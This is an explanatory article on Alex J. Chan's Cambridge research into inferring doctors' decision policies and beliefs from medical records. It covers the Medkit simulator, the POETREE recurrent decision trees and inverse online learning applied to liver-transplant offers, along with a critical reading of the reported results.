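# Alex J. Chan's research on interpretable policy learning and inverse reinforcement learning

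## Inferring how people decide, and testing the inference on simulated patients

Interpretable policy learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer how people make decisions from records of what they did, and to describe the result in a form that a person can read and check. Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related and looks for the goal behind the behaviour. Between 2020 and 2022, Alex J. Chan worked on both at the University of Cambridge, in the research group of Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning and medicine. Most of this work concerns doctors. Hospitals keep long records of what doctors saw and what they did next, but these mostly leave out the doctors' reasons.

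### Basic concepts

Suppose a patient on a general ward has pneumonia. At eight in the morning his blood oxygen saturation is 93%, and the doctor decides to wait. At noon it is 90%, and she starts oxygen therapy. At four it is 95%, and she leaves the mask on. His record alternates between observations and actions, in time order, until he goes home. Such a record of one patient is called a *trajectory*. The question is what we can learn about how the doctor decides from this trajectory and a few thousand like it.

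The record fits several explanations. She may have a cut-off at 92%, or she may have no cut-off and have reacted to the drop since the morning. Her last few patients may have convinced her that early oxygen works well, or she may care so much about avoiding a transfer to intensive care that the discomfort of a mask hardly matters to her.

A *policy* is a rule, possibly probabilistic, that gives the action chosen for what the decision-maker has observed. "Give oxygen when saturation is below 92%" is a policy, and so is "give oxygen four times out of five when saturation is below 92%". Chan's master's dissertation, *Interpretable Policy Learning* (2020), sets out the textbook setting, in which the decision-maker sees the full state of the world and needs no other information. On a ward, the doctor sees a saturation reading and a temperature but not the state of the infection in the lung. This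 is called *partial observability*, and it makes the patient's history matter. A saturation of 92% is a worse sign after a morning at 97% than after a week at 92%.

*Imitation learning* means learning a policy that reproduces a demonstrator's actions. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, is supervised prediction of the action from the observations. Chan notes that it has been used to fly drones and drive cars, but small errors carry the imitator into situations that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow. A robot can overcome this problem by practising. In medicine, an untrained algorithm can't be allowed to experiment with drugs that might harm patients, so it has to learn *offline*, from existing records only.

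A *reward function* is a numerical score for states or actions that represents what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for the policy with the highest expected total, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive states and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. For patients, R is hard to write down. Whether the patient died is easy to score, but it is one number at the end of a stay, and Chan considers it not very informative. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead starts with the behaviour and infers a reward function that would make it sensible.

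A large neural network might predict the next oxygen order very well and still give no insight into why the doctor made it. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) observe in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that most work on IRL uses the inferred reward as a mathematical step towards imitating the demonstrator well, and rarely examines the reward itself. Most of it also assumes that the demonstrator is ideal or nearly so, which is a problem if the aim is to find where doctors go wrong. Chan wanted to explain doctors' decisions. His dissertation describes a tool to "de-bug a doctor's decision making process" that has learned her usual practice and can alert her when she seems to have overlooked something.

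### The papers

The dissertation, dated August 2020, contains two attempts at readable models of doctors' decisions, one applied to the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and the other, built from decision trees, to the treatment of cystic fibrosis. (Chan named the second InterPoLe, but it is different from the INTERPOLE that Alihan Hüyük and others in the same group published in 2021.) Chan was lead author of two papers in 2021. One introduced AVRIL, a Bayesian form of IRL that infers the goal a person pursued. The other, *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment* (Chan, Bica and colleagues, 2021), or Medkit, supplies simulated medical data. Two more methods followed in 2022. POETREE, with Alizée Pace as lead author, represents the rule a doctor followed as a decision tree, and inverse online learning, again led by Chan, models beliefs that change with experience. The van der Schaar Lab lists Chan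 among its 2024 PhD graduates. This section begins with Medkit, out of chronological order, because it deals with a problem that all the other methods share.

### The missing ground truth

Researchers can easily test a model's predictions by holding back some of the records and comparing the actions it predicts with the recorded ones. This is called *action matching*, and it is usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They can't test an explanation this way because they would need to compare it with the *ground truth*, the actual policy, belief or reward behind the data, which hospital records do not contain.

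Suppose the doctor on the ward goes by breathing rate alone. Patients who breathe fast tend to have low saturation, so a model that splits patients by saturation will predict her orders nearly as well as one that splits them by breathing rate, even on held-back records. Its explanation of her decisions will still be wrong, but the error would show only in patients who don't fit that pattern, such as someone breathing fast from fright with normal saturation, and the records may hold very few of them.

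Chan and colleagues make the same point about decision trees. Medical guidelines are often trees, so it is reasonable to expect some tree-like structure in doctors' decisions. But when an algorithm finds a tree in real data, nobody can tell whether the doctors followed it or it is an artifact of the algorithm. They also doubt that asking the doctors would help much, because they think a clinician's policy is difficult, perhaps impossible, to put into words.

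The slides of van der Schaar's *Quantitative Epistemology*, a talk on the group's programme, describe two simulated decision-makers who diagnose patients, one too slow to revise beliefs and the other too optimistic. With a correct diagnosis worth 10, IRL estimated the penalty for a wrong one at 26 ± 3 for the first decision-maker and 27 ± 3 for the second. IRL therefore produced practically the same reward function for two different faults, which we can tell only because the faults were built into the simulation.

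Simulation is attractive because whoever writes the policy knows the right answer, but simulators are usually less realistic than real data. *ADCB* (2021), which presents a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, says that simulators avoid unverifiable assumptions but are often too simple to capture important aspects of real applications. Chan and colleagues make similar criticisms of earlier medical simulators, which may model a cancer with a handful of differential equations. An alternative is to train a generator of synthetic records on real ones, but existing generators treat the doctor's actions as extra columns in the table, so one cannot change how the doctor decides while keeping the patients the same.

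### How Medkit works

Medkit is a free Python package that Chan and colleagues presented in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its central object is the *scenario*, which has three parts. The *domain* is the medical setting and determines the possible observations and actions. The *environment* models how patients change, and the *policy* models how clinicians act. A user chooses one of each and receives a batch of artificial trajectories. The example on the package page generates 1,000 for training and 200 for testing.

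What makes the parts interchangeable is a way of writing the probability of a whole record. Let xₜ be the observations at time t (with fixed facts such as height included in x₁) and yₜ the action. Then

p(record) = [ P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) × … ] × [ Q(y₁ | x₁) × Q(y₂ | x₁, x₂, y₁) × … ]

The first bracket is the environment, which predicts the next readings from everything so far. The second is the policy, which predicts what the doctor will do from everything so far. Any joint distribution can be written this way, so the equation by itself involves no assumptions about medicine. Fitting a separate model to each bracket lets a user replace the policy Q that the real doctors followed with another one.

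To test an IRL method, for instance, a researcher picks a reward function, computes the best policy for it, and uses that policy to treat the simulated patients. The researcher then gives the IRL method only the resulting records and compares the reward function it infers with the original.

The simulated patients come from models that Chan and colleagues trained on real data with extra privacy protection. The Wards domain draws on 6,321 patients at the Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center between 2013 and 2016. It has readings about every four hours, 35 measurements that vary over time, and one to three yes-or-no decisions about oxygen devices, which give two, four or eight possible actions. The intensive-care domain draws on 23,106 patients in Amsterdam and uses hourly steps, with decisions about ventilation, antibiotics and oxygen.

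Medkit has four environment models. The simplest is a recurrent neural network that predicts a patient's next readings from the past ones. A second adds a correction for a bias in hospital data. Sicker patients get more treatment, so a model without the correction can learn that oxygen makes people worse. This error matters much more in Medkit than in ordinary forecasting, because a user may install a policy that gives oxygen to patients who would never have had it. The other two models assume that the readings depend on a patient's hidden state, which is one of a finite number of disease stages in one model and changes continuously in the other.

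### Five ways to vary the clinician

All the built-in policies have the same form. A simulated clinician scores each possible action based on the part of the history they consider, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The user can vary five things.

First, the structure can be known. If the policy is a decision tree, a researcher can check whether an algorithm finds that tree.

The second is the length of memory, which Chan and colleagues call Markovianity. They define it as the smallest number of past steps needed to produce the same policy as the whole history. A doctor who looks only at the current chart needs no past steps, and one who compares it with the previous one needs one step.

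Third, clinicians overlook things. Medkit models this by removing variables before they reach the policy, and measures "rationality" as the share of variables left. This measure is crude because it counts every variable equally. On the Wards data, a doctor who misses only oxygen saturation would score 34/35, or 0.97, while one who ignores ten irrelevant blood tests would score 0.71.

Consistency is the fourth. Some doctors always do the same thing with the same history and others now and then follow a gut feeling. The *consistency parameter*, β, says how reliably a chooser picks the higher-scored action. If q(a) is the score of action a, then

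P(a) = exp(β·q(a)) / Σ exp(β·q(b)), with the sum over all available actions b.

If two actions have scores of 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the better one is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1). This is 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1, and 0.99 at β = 5. Errors are more common when the scores are close. With scores of 1 and 0.9, the probability of choosing the better action is only 0.62 even at β = 5.

Only the product of β and the difference in scores affects the probabilities in the formula. Scores of 1 and 0 with β = 5 therefore produce the same behaviour as scores of 5 and 0 with β = 1. Someone inferring scores from choices can't tell a reliable doctor with a mild preference from an erratic one with a strong preference unless something else fixes the scale.

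Lastly, real datasets almost always mix the decisions of many people. Medkit can combine several policies with chosen weights, say 70% of one and 30% of another. Such a mixture can also be mistaken for something else. If one doctor would always give a certain patient oxygen and another never would, an equal mix of the two looks like a single doctor with β = 0. Medkit's formula applies the weights afresh at every step, so the order of the decisions doesn't help distinguish two doctors from one. On a real ward, one doctor may see the same patient for days, and that continuity might reveal that there are two.

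The environment has its own settings. One is *hidden confounding*, where the clinician sees something that the analyst does not. Suppose our doctor gives oxygen because the patient's lips are blue, but the dataset doesn't record lip color. A method that uses only the dataset will attribute the decision to some other variable correlated with blue lips. Medkit creates hidden confounding by letting a variable influence both the patient's course and the doctor's choice, then deleting that variable from the data. It can also add noise to the readings, as faulty equipment or a typing error would, and leave some of them out.

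### What the demonstrations found

In their first demonstration, Chan and colleagues trained four imitation algorithms, plain behavioural cloning and three more elaborate methods, on simulated clinicians of varying consistency. As expected, all four did worse as the clinicians became more erratic, but their ranking also changed. Behavioural cloning was last by a small margin when the clinicians were most consistent, but did best on average when they were most erratic. Chan and colleagues infer that some of the more complicated methods are not robust to this sort of behaviour. The evidence is modest, since they ran all their experiments on a 2016 laptop and had to adapt one of the elaborate methods, which was built for continuous actions. Still, the change in ranking is a good reason not to choose a method based on one dataset, because a real hospital dataset has only one level of consistency,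 and that level is unknown.

A second experiment compared behavioural cloning with AVRIL. In Acrobot, a standard game in which the learner swings up a pendulum, results varied so much during training that neither method came out ahead. On Medkit data, their AUROC scores on held-out actions differed clearly. This supports using a stable measure, but it has little to do with knowing the true policy, since held-out AUROC measures action matching and anyone can compute it on real records.

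The third demonstration does use the ground truth. Chan and colleagues fitted a linear classifier, which predicts an action from a weighted sum of the patient's features, and compared its weights with those of the policy that had generated the data. This shows directly whether the classifier relies on the same features as the simulated clinician. They rightly call it a toy example, since the classifier and the clinician both have one weight per feature, which makes them easy to compare. Comparing a decision tree with a neural network is harder.

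### How realistic the patients are

The *predictive score* is one of two measures, both on the Wards data, of how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones. A network trains on 500 synthetic trajectories and then makes predictions on real patients. Trajectories from three of the four environment models give an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on the model and the number of possible actions. Those from the simplest model, a plain recurrent network, give 0.56 to 0.67, which is not far above chance. Chan and colleagues give no score for a network trained on real records, so we can't tell how much worse the predictions are when the training data is synthetic.

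The *discriminative score* measures how well a classifier can tell synthetic patients from real ones, but the paper defines it inconsistently. The main text describes it as an AUROC, while the appendix defines it as the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 0.5, so that 0 means the classifier does no better than guessing and 0.5 means it is always right. The appendix must be correct, because the reported values run from 0.17 to 0.42, which as AUROCs would all be worse than chance. The three better models score 0.17 to 0.26, which means that the classifier labels 67% to 76% of trajectories correctly after training on only 200. For the simplest model, it labels 88% to 92% correctly. Chan and colleagues take the scores as confirmation that the trajectories are not unrepresentative. That seems fair, if a bit generous, for the three better models, but it is hard to see how the scores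 support it for the simplest one.

Chan and colleagues concede that Medkit is limited by how well it models what happens to patients under a given policy, but argue that this matters less when the aim is to infer the policy. Their argument has some merit. If an artificial patient's saturation moves in a slightly unrealistic way, the simulated doctor still responds by a known rule, so it is still valid to test whether a method can find that rule. However, the method may score differently on real patients.

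If a method recovers the planted tree from Medkit data every time, it can find a tree where there is one, at least with that much data and noise. A larger limitation is that this doesn't show whether the doctors in Los Angeles decide by trees. If they don't, a method that can only output trees will still output one. Failure is more informative, because if a method misses a planted rule, there is little reason to believe a rule it reports from hospital data.

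Chan and colleagues offer Medkit for developing and benchmarking algorithms. They say that its data are no substitute for real data in training those algorithms, and that an algorithm's performance in the real world is what ultimately matters.

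## Explaining decisions by a rule: decision trees that remember the patient's history

A decision tree is a flow chart in which the answer to each question, such as whether the patient's oxygen saturation is below 92%, leads to another question or to an action. An ordinary tree uses only the current readings, but doctors also remember earlier visits. *POETREE*, short for Policy Extraction through Decision Trees (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022), describes a tree that learns offline and passes a summary of the past from one visit to the next.

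### How the tree works

At each visit the tree has two inputs, the current observations and a *history vector*, which is a short list of numbers from the visit before. Every question in the tree is a *gate*. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score s, and sends the patient to the right with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

This is the sigmoid function, which gives 0.5 at s = 0, 0.6 at s = 0.4 and 0.98 at s = 4. The probability changes smoothly with the weights, so a computer can train the whole tree by making many small adjustments to them, which hard yes-or-no questions don't allow.

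A path through the tree ends at a *leaf*, and the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the way. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every action. Suppose the first gate sends a patient right with probability 0.6, straight to a leaf where the probability of treatment is 0.9. On the left, a second gate splits evenly between two leaves with treatment probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so the patient reaches each of these with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Averaging over all three leaves gives

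0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66,

while the most probable leaf alone gives 0.9. Pace and colleagues take the tree's decision from the most probable leaf, which has the advantage that a reader can follow a single path, and use the average to express confidence. Both outputs favor treatment here, but they can disagree. If the leaves held 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the average would be 0.40 and the most probable leaf would still favor treatment.

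Each leaf also holds a history vector for the next visit and a prediction of the next observations. The tree stays the same from visit to visit, and only its inputs change. In the standard version, the history vector depends only on which leaf was the most probable, so a tree with eight leaves can pass on only eight different history vectors. Pace and colleagues intend the predicted observations to represent what the doctor expected to happen. But training compares them mainly with what did happen, so it is hard to tell whether they reflect the doctor's expectations or are just good forecasts.

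The main part of the training loss, for one visit, is

−Σ (probability of reaching the leaf) × log(probability that the leaf gives to the doctor's actual action),

with the sum over all leaves. If the doctor did not treat the patient in the first example, the loss is 1.54, and 1.38 of it comes from the leaf with a treatment probability of 0.9. Training can lower the loss by changing that leaf or by sending such patients elsewhere. Two smaller terms penalize errors in the predicted observations, and predictions that would lead the tree to a different action from the one it chooses on the real observations.

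The algorithm grows the tree during training, starting from a small one. It repeatedly replaces a leaf with a gate and two new leaves, trains the new part, and keeps the split if it improves AUROC on a separate validation set. When no further split helps, it retrains the whole tree and prunes branches that patients rarely reach. On the Alzheimer's data, the final trees were 3.3 questions deep on average.

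### A rival based on beliefs

Pace and colleagues compare POETREE mainly with INTERPOLE, an earlier method from the same group. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2021) describes INTERPOLE, which models a doctor who holds a probability for each possible diagnosis. With three diagnoses (normal, mild cognitive impairment and dementia), these probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about a diagnosis. After each test, the point moves according to the doctor's own assumptions about how the disease progresses and how reliable the tests are. INTERPOLE infers these assumptions from the records and allows them to be wrong.

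Every action also has a point, and the closer the doctor's belief is to that point, the more likely she is to choose the action. The probability of the action is proportional to exp(−η·d²), where d is the distance between the belief and the point, and η plays the same role as the consistency parameter β. With two actions, a straight line divides the triangle into two regions, one for each action.

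Hüyük and colleagues tested this on a simulated doctor who trusted negative test results too much and declared a patient healthy at about 90% confidence. INTERPOLE recovered the 90% threshold. Another method, which first estimated the test's actual reliability and assumed the doctor knew it, put the threshold at about 70%, although it predicted similar behavior.

### Results on simulated and real patients

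Pace and colleagues used one simulated dataset and two real ones. The table gives each method's AUROC scores and the clinicians' ratings of how well they could understand it.

| Method | Simulated treatment | MRI orders | Antibiotics | Understandability (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POETREE | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 7.3 |
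| Static tree, no history | – | 0.53 | 0.50 | 9.3 |

The simulation follows 1,000 patients over nine visits and includes ten irrelevant measurements. Its rule is to treat anyone who tested positive at the current visit or either of the previous two. POETREE predicts the treatments almost perfectly, but so does the recurrent network, which offers no readable rule. Pace and colleagues show the learned tree in a figure but don't measure how closely it matches the true rule. They also had trouble training the standard version on these data and switched to leaves that compute the new history vector from the old one. The only test with a known rule therefore used a more complicated memory than the hospital experiments did.

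The MRI data come from 1,625 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. At each visit, the task is to predict whether the doctor orders a brain scan, given a three-category dementia rating and the result of the previous scan, if there was one. POETREE's lead over the recurrent network, 0.62 against 0.59, is smaller than the network's standard error of 0.04. INTERPOLE's 0.44 is worse than chance, whereas Hüyük and colleagues reported 0.60 for it on nearly the same data. Something probably went wrong in the later run of INTERPOLE, which also weakens the comparison on the simulated patients.

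For antibiotics, the data cover 4,222 intensive-care patients and eight measurements, such as temperature and white blood cell count. POETREE again slightly outperforms the network, 0.68 to 0.67, but has a worse Brier score, 0.19 against 0.16. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a prescription, 0 for none), so lower is better.

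Neither network score was hard to beat. In *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023) scored 0.72 on the MRI task and 0.83 on antibiotics with their own recurrent networks, and 0.66 on the MRI task with plain logistic regression. They took POETREE's scores from the original paper and prepared the antibiotics data slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but the 0.15 gap on antibiotics is large. A probable reason is that whether the patient was already receiving antibiotics had the biggest influence on today's prescription in their analysis, and POETREE's history vector does not include the recorded prescription. It depends on past measurements and the leaves they led to.

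### The tree that readers see

Pace and colleagues trace three typical patients through the MRI tree. Patient B has questionable impairment and a small hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The tree selects another scan to monitor the disease, with fairly low confidence. The history vector then changes the tree for the next visit, where even an acceptable scan may lead to another one if the dementia rating has changed. At the last visit, the rating is severe and the diagnosis is clear. The tree selects no scan, with more confidence than before. This agrees with published guidance that doctors should investigate only until they have confirmed the diagnosis.

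INTERPOLE can represent this pattern, with many scans for mild impairment and few for dementia, because a straight line can separate the corner for mild impairment from the other two. Pace and colleagues argue that it cannot, on the grounds that the pattern would need disconnected regions. The policy they fitted did lack the pattern.

The tree in the figures is a simplified version of the one that training produces. The original gates combine every observation with the history vector, which nobody could read as a flow chart. To simplify a gate, Pace and colleagues first add the history's contribution to the constant, then keep only the observation with the largest weight. Suppose the score of a gate is

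2.0 × (dementia rating, from 0 to 1) + 1.5 × (1 if the hippocampus is small) − 1.5,

where the last number includes the history. A patient with a rating of 0.5 and a small hippocampus has a score of 1.0 and goes right with probability 0.73. The simplified gate asks only whether the rating is above 0.75, and sends the same patient left. If the history raises the last number to −0.5 by the next visit, the threshold drops to 0.25. A reader would see that the threshold has moved but not why, because the numbers in the history vector have no clinical meaning.

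Simplifying the gates lowers accuracy from 77.6% to 74.7% on the MRI data and from 79.9% to 75.9% on antibiotics. Pace and colleagues recover a little of this accuracy by adjusting the thresholds with the predicted observations. In a separate comparison on the MRI data, simplification lowers AUROC from 0.62 to 0.59. The 0.62 in the results table is therefore the score of the original, unreadable tree, and the readable one only ties with the recurrent network. Pace and colleagues also tried pushing small weights towards zero during training so that simplification would not reduce performance. This worked, but AUROC was then 0.52 both with and without simplification.

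Simplifying the tree may hurt performance more in other settings. In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) built their own version of the tree and found that the simplification steps "drastically reduced" its performance, so they left them out.

The understandability ratings come from five practising UK clinicians, who did not know which method the researchers had proposed. They said that the flow chart was closest to how they work, but that the history vector was hard to interpret. Pace and colleagues admit that a reliable survey would need more people. The way the policies were presented also favored POETREE. For the recurrent network, the clinicians saw tables with eight unexplained decimals per visit, so their rating of 0.3 is unsurprising. POETREE's best setting on these data also carries eight numbers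 between visits, but the flow charts absorbed them into their thresholds. The ratings also measure only whether clinicians feel that they understand a policy, and a better test would be to have them predict what it does with a new patient.

### Flagging unusual decisions

A model of usual practice can be used to find visits where a doctor departed from that practice. Pace and colleagues call a visit anomalous if the model predicts a scan with 90% certainty and the doctor doesn't order one. Such visits make up 8.4% of the data. In some cases a later scan "corrects" the omission. They take this to suggest that doctors investigated 6.7% of patients late. Hüyük and colleagues had used INTERPOLE to find belated diagnoses in a similar share, 6.5% of patients, but the two methods may have flagged different patients.

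So many confident exceptions seem odd from a model whose AUROC is 0.62. Pace and colleagues reply that its probabilities are well calibrated, and cite its Brier score of 0.18. In a calibrated model, for example, about 90% of the visits given a 90% probability of a scan do have one. Calibration is reasonable to ask for, since a model can rank patients poorly overall and still be right about the few cases where it is confident. But a Brier score of 0.18 is weak evidence of calibration. If three visits in four had a scan, predicting 75% for every visit would give 0.19 without using any information about the patients.

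Even if the predictions were perfectly calibrated, one in ten visits with a 90% prediction would have no scan, so the lack of a scan would not by itself make these visits mistakes.

The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. In a calibrated model, at most 10% of predictions made with 90% confidence or more can be wrong. For these errors to make up 8.4% of all visits, the model would have to be that confident at 84% of visits or more, and its Brier score could then be no higher than 0.12. The reported score is 0.18, which suggests that the model is overconfident, at least if the 8.4% is a share of all visits. One possible cause is the choice of output, because Pace and colleagues do not specify whether the 90% comes from the average or from the most probable leaf. The prediction for the patient in the first example would be 90% certain by one and 66% by the other.

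Doctors may also consider information that the model doesn't include. Pace and colleagues report that late scans are more common among women, patients over 75 and carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. They read this as a sign that high-risk groups wait longer. However, the model's only inputs are the dementia rating and the last scan, so a doctor who sensibly takes age into account will look anomalous. When Deuschel and colleagues added age and gender to their own model of the same decisions, its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.76. A flagged decision is a good reason to check the patient's chart, but these data don't support calling it an error.

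### Other ways to represent history

Deuschel and colleagues instead use an unreadable network to process the history and produce the weights of a small linear model, which predicts the action from today's observations. A doctor can read today's weights exactly, but not how the history led to them. This version scored 0.72 on MRI orders and 0.82 on antibiotics, about the same as a fully opaque network. The weights also change in ways that make medical sense. For example, once a patient is on antibiotics, a high creatinine level, which can indicate kidney damage, makes continuing them less likely.

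Matsson and colleagues tried a simpler approach to test whether the history vector is necessary. They gave ordinary trees and linear models the current observations, the last treatment, and running totals of past observations and treatments. The table compares AUROC on four tasks.

| Task | Ordinary tree, last treatment only | Ordinary tree with history summary | Recurrent tree, as in POETREE | Recurrent network |
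|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI orders | 0.538 | 0.650 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis drugs | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.900 | 0.968 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.906 | 0.923 | 0.770 | 0.957 |
| Chronic lung disease treatment | 0.950 | 0.967 | 0.819 | 0.965 |

The ordinary tree with a history summary beats the recurrent tree on all four tasks, and its inputs have names a doctor would recognize. On three of the tasks, the recurrent tree does worse than a tree that uses only the last treatment. Tuning may partly explain this, since Pace and colleagues warn that their trees are hard to train reliably, and Matsson and colleagues tried only five random settings for each split of the data. They also took probabilities from the most probable leaf alone, which leaves few distinct values for ranking patients. Even so, the gaps on sepsis and lung disease are too large to dismiss.

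Someone has to choose the hand-made summaries, and the choice can greatly affect how well a tree predicts decisions. For MRI orders, the ordinary tree's AUROC is 0.650 with totals, 0.582 with averages and 0.544 with maximums. A tree that uses familiar variables can also be too large to understand as a whole. Matsson and colleagues needed around 30 leaves to predict changes of arthritis drug about as well as possible, although the path for any one patient was fairly short.

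The high scores in the table also need careful interpretation. Doctors usually continue the treatment they have started, so a model can score 0.95 by predicting that they will, while explaining very little about why they change it. In the sepsis data, the last treatment predicted the next one less well for patients whose condition was changing quickly, and these are the patients whose treatment most needs explaining.

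In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), Matsson concludes that simple totals and recent information are enough for accurate, readable models across these tasks. He then uses such models to build new policies that may choose only among the treatments doctors most often give to similar patients. This keeps each new policy close enough to current practice for researchers to evaluate it on existing records, and it might reduce arbitrary differences between doctors. In the doctoral thesis *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* (2025), Pace also aims for policies that could support doctors' decisions, and requires them to be transparent and robust to causal biases in the data. When a policy is meant to support decisions, it matters less whether a tree reflects how doctors really think. A hospital that adopts a rule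 needs to know whether it is good for patients, and accurate predictions of what doctors did don't show that.

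## Explaining decisions by beliefs that change with experience

Suppose a transplant surgeon is offered the same kind of liver in January and again in June, for two similar patients with the same history. A fixed policy gives the same answer both times. Even POETREE does, because its history vector summarizes the patient's past, not the surgeon's. But if she accepted the liver in January and the patient died, she may decline the one in June because the death changed her beliefs about such transplants, correctly or not.

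*Online learning* means learning from a stream of cases while having to act on them. In *Inverse Online Learning*, Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) try to work backwards from a record of cases, actions and outcomes to infer what the decision-maker believed at each point and how each outcome changed her beliefs. The record follows a decision-maker from patient to patient, rather than a patient from visit to visit as in POETREE.

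The beliefs are about treatment effects. Every patient has two *potential outcomes*, one with the treatment and one without, and only one of them happens. The true treatment effect is the expected outcome with treatment minus the expected outcome without it. The *perceived treatment effect* is what the decision-maker believes this difference to be. If a transplant would add four years to a patient's life on average, but the surgeon thinks it would take away one, the true effect is 4 and the perceived effect is −1.

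Chan and colleagues make three assumptions. *Mutual observability* means that the data contain exactly the information the decision-maker had when she chose. *Perceived optimality* means that she picks the action she believes will give the best outcome or, if her choices are partly random, that she is more likely to act when the perceived effect is larger. *Continual adaptation* means that her policy may change from one case to the next. This last assumption excludes nothing, because it also allows a policy that never changes. Chan and colleagues admit that the other two are generally impossible to verify, but argue that without them there would be little chance of learning anything meaningful. None of the assumptions requires her to learn well, so she may give too much weight to recent deaths and never arrive at the true effect.

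### How the model works

The surgeon's *memory* is a list of numbers that summarizes her experience so far. After each case, a neural network takes the old memory, the patient's features, the action and the outcome, and produces a probability distribution for the new memory. Another network converts the memory into one weight per feature. Multiplying the next patient's features by these weights and adding up the results gives the perceived effect, τ. The probability that she accepts the offer is then

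P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(τ − c))),

where c is the threshold that τ must exceed for acceptance to be more likely than not. The slope α plays the same role as the consistency parameter β.

Suppose there are two features, the severity of the patient's illness and the donor's age, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The patient scores 1 and the donor 0.5. If the surgeon's weights are 0.6 and −0.8, the perceived effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. With α = 5 and c = 0, she accepts with probability 0.73. The patient dies, and the new memory lowers the weight on severity to 0.3. For an identical offer, the perceived effect is now −0.1, and she accepts with probability 0.38.

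The memory excludes the current patient. Otherwise, the network could tailor the weights to each patient, and the weights would no longer describe the surgeon's general view of what matters.

In principle, accepting and declining each have their own weights, but only the difference between them affects the decision. Weights of (0.6, −0.8) for accepting and (0, 0) for declining lead to the same choices as (1.6, 0.2) and (1, 1). Chan and colleagues therefore fix the weights for declining at zero, so one can't determine from the weights whether a surgeon is optimistic about transplants or pessimistic about waiting.

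Nobody can observe the memory, so training has to find likely memories and good settings for the networks at the same time. The exact probability of the recorded decisions is an average over every possible sequence of memories, which is too hard to compute. Chan and colleagues therefore add a network that estimates the memory at each step from the whole record, including later cases. Training raises a score that rewards estimated memories for making the actual decisions probable and penalizes them for differing from what the model predicts from past cases alone. Without this penalty, an estimated memory could just encode the decision it is supposed to explain. The score is called a *variational bound* because it cannot exceed the log-probability of the recorded decisions, so training can use it as a substitute.

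At any one moment, the model is an ordinary logistic regression, but its weights respond to experience, which is new. Outcomes affect the weights only through the memory, and training never compares the perceived effect with actual survival. Chan and colleagues can interpret the result as a belief about outcomes, rather than just a score that predicts acceptance, only because they assume perceived optimality.

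### A simulated learner

Hospital records don't contain beliefs, so Chan and colleagues also tested the method on simulated learners. Each case had five features, and the outcome of each action was a weighted sum of them. A learner started with random weights and updated those for the action it had taken:

new weights = old weights − λ × (predicted outcome − actual outcome) × features,

where λ is the learning rate. Under this rule, the death in the surgeon's example would have lowered the weight for donor age as well, by half as much as the weight for severity.

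Over 10,000 runs of 50 cases each, the method was right 99% of the time about which action the learner thought was better. A fixed estimate of the true treatment effect was right only 52% of the time, because the learners' beliefs were largely unrelated to the true effect. Chan and colleagues designed this test to make existing approaches fail, and call it "an extreme example".

The 99% score shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The simulated learners satisfied all of them, and they also had linear beliefs and chose actions using the same formula as the model. The score measures only whether the method identified which action looked better to the learner. It doesn't measure whether the method correctly inferred the learner's weights or reaction to an outcome, which are the main findings of the hospital study.

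### Liver offers

The hospital data come from the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit organisation that manages the US transplant waiting list. When a liver becomes available, a transplant centre receives an offer for one of its patients and accepts or declines it. The outcome is how long the patient survives. Chan and colleagues report about 500,000 patients at 31 centres, but this is probably the number of offers, since *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) reports only 308,912 liver patients in the national data for 1995 to 2020.

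Chan and colleagues trained the model on 114,314 records from one centre and tested it on 14,295 from another. It predicted the second centre's decisions with an AUROC of 0.824, against 0.803 for a deep network and 0.798 for a linear model, both trained by behavioural cloning. The linear model is the most useful comparison because it also uses one weight per feature but keeps the weights fixed. The gain is modest but larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.006.

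Counterfactual IRL, which Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, scored only 0.553. It estimates what would happen under each action and explains a decision by how much the expert seems to value each of these outcomes. Chan and colleagues adapted it to single decisions by estimating the true effect of accepting a liver and assuming that the clinician picks the better option. Because survival is the only outcome, there are no trade-offs to infer, so this is hardly a test of the original method. The low score does show that clinicians' decisions bore little relation to the estimated survival benefit. The clinicians may have had mistaken beliefs, as inverse online learning would suggest, or they may have cared about more than this patient's survival. The estimates may also have been poor, which is how Chan and colleagues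 explain the score.

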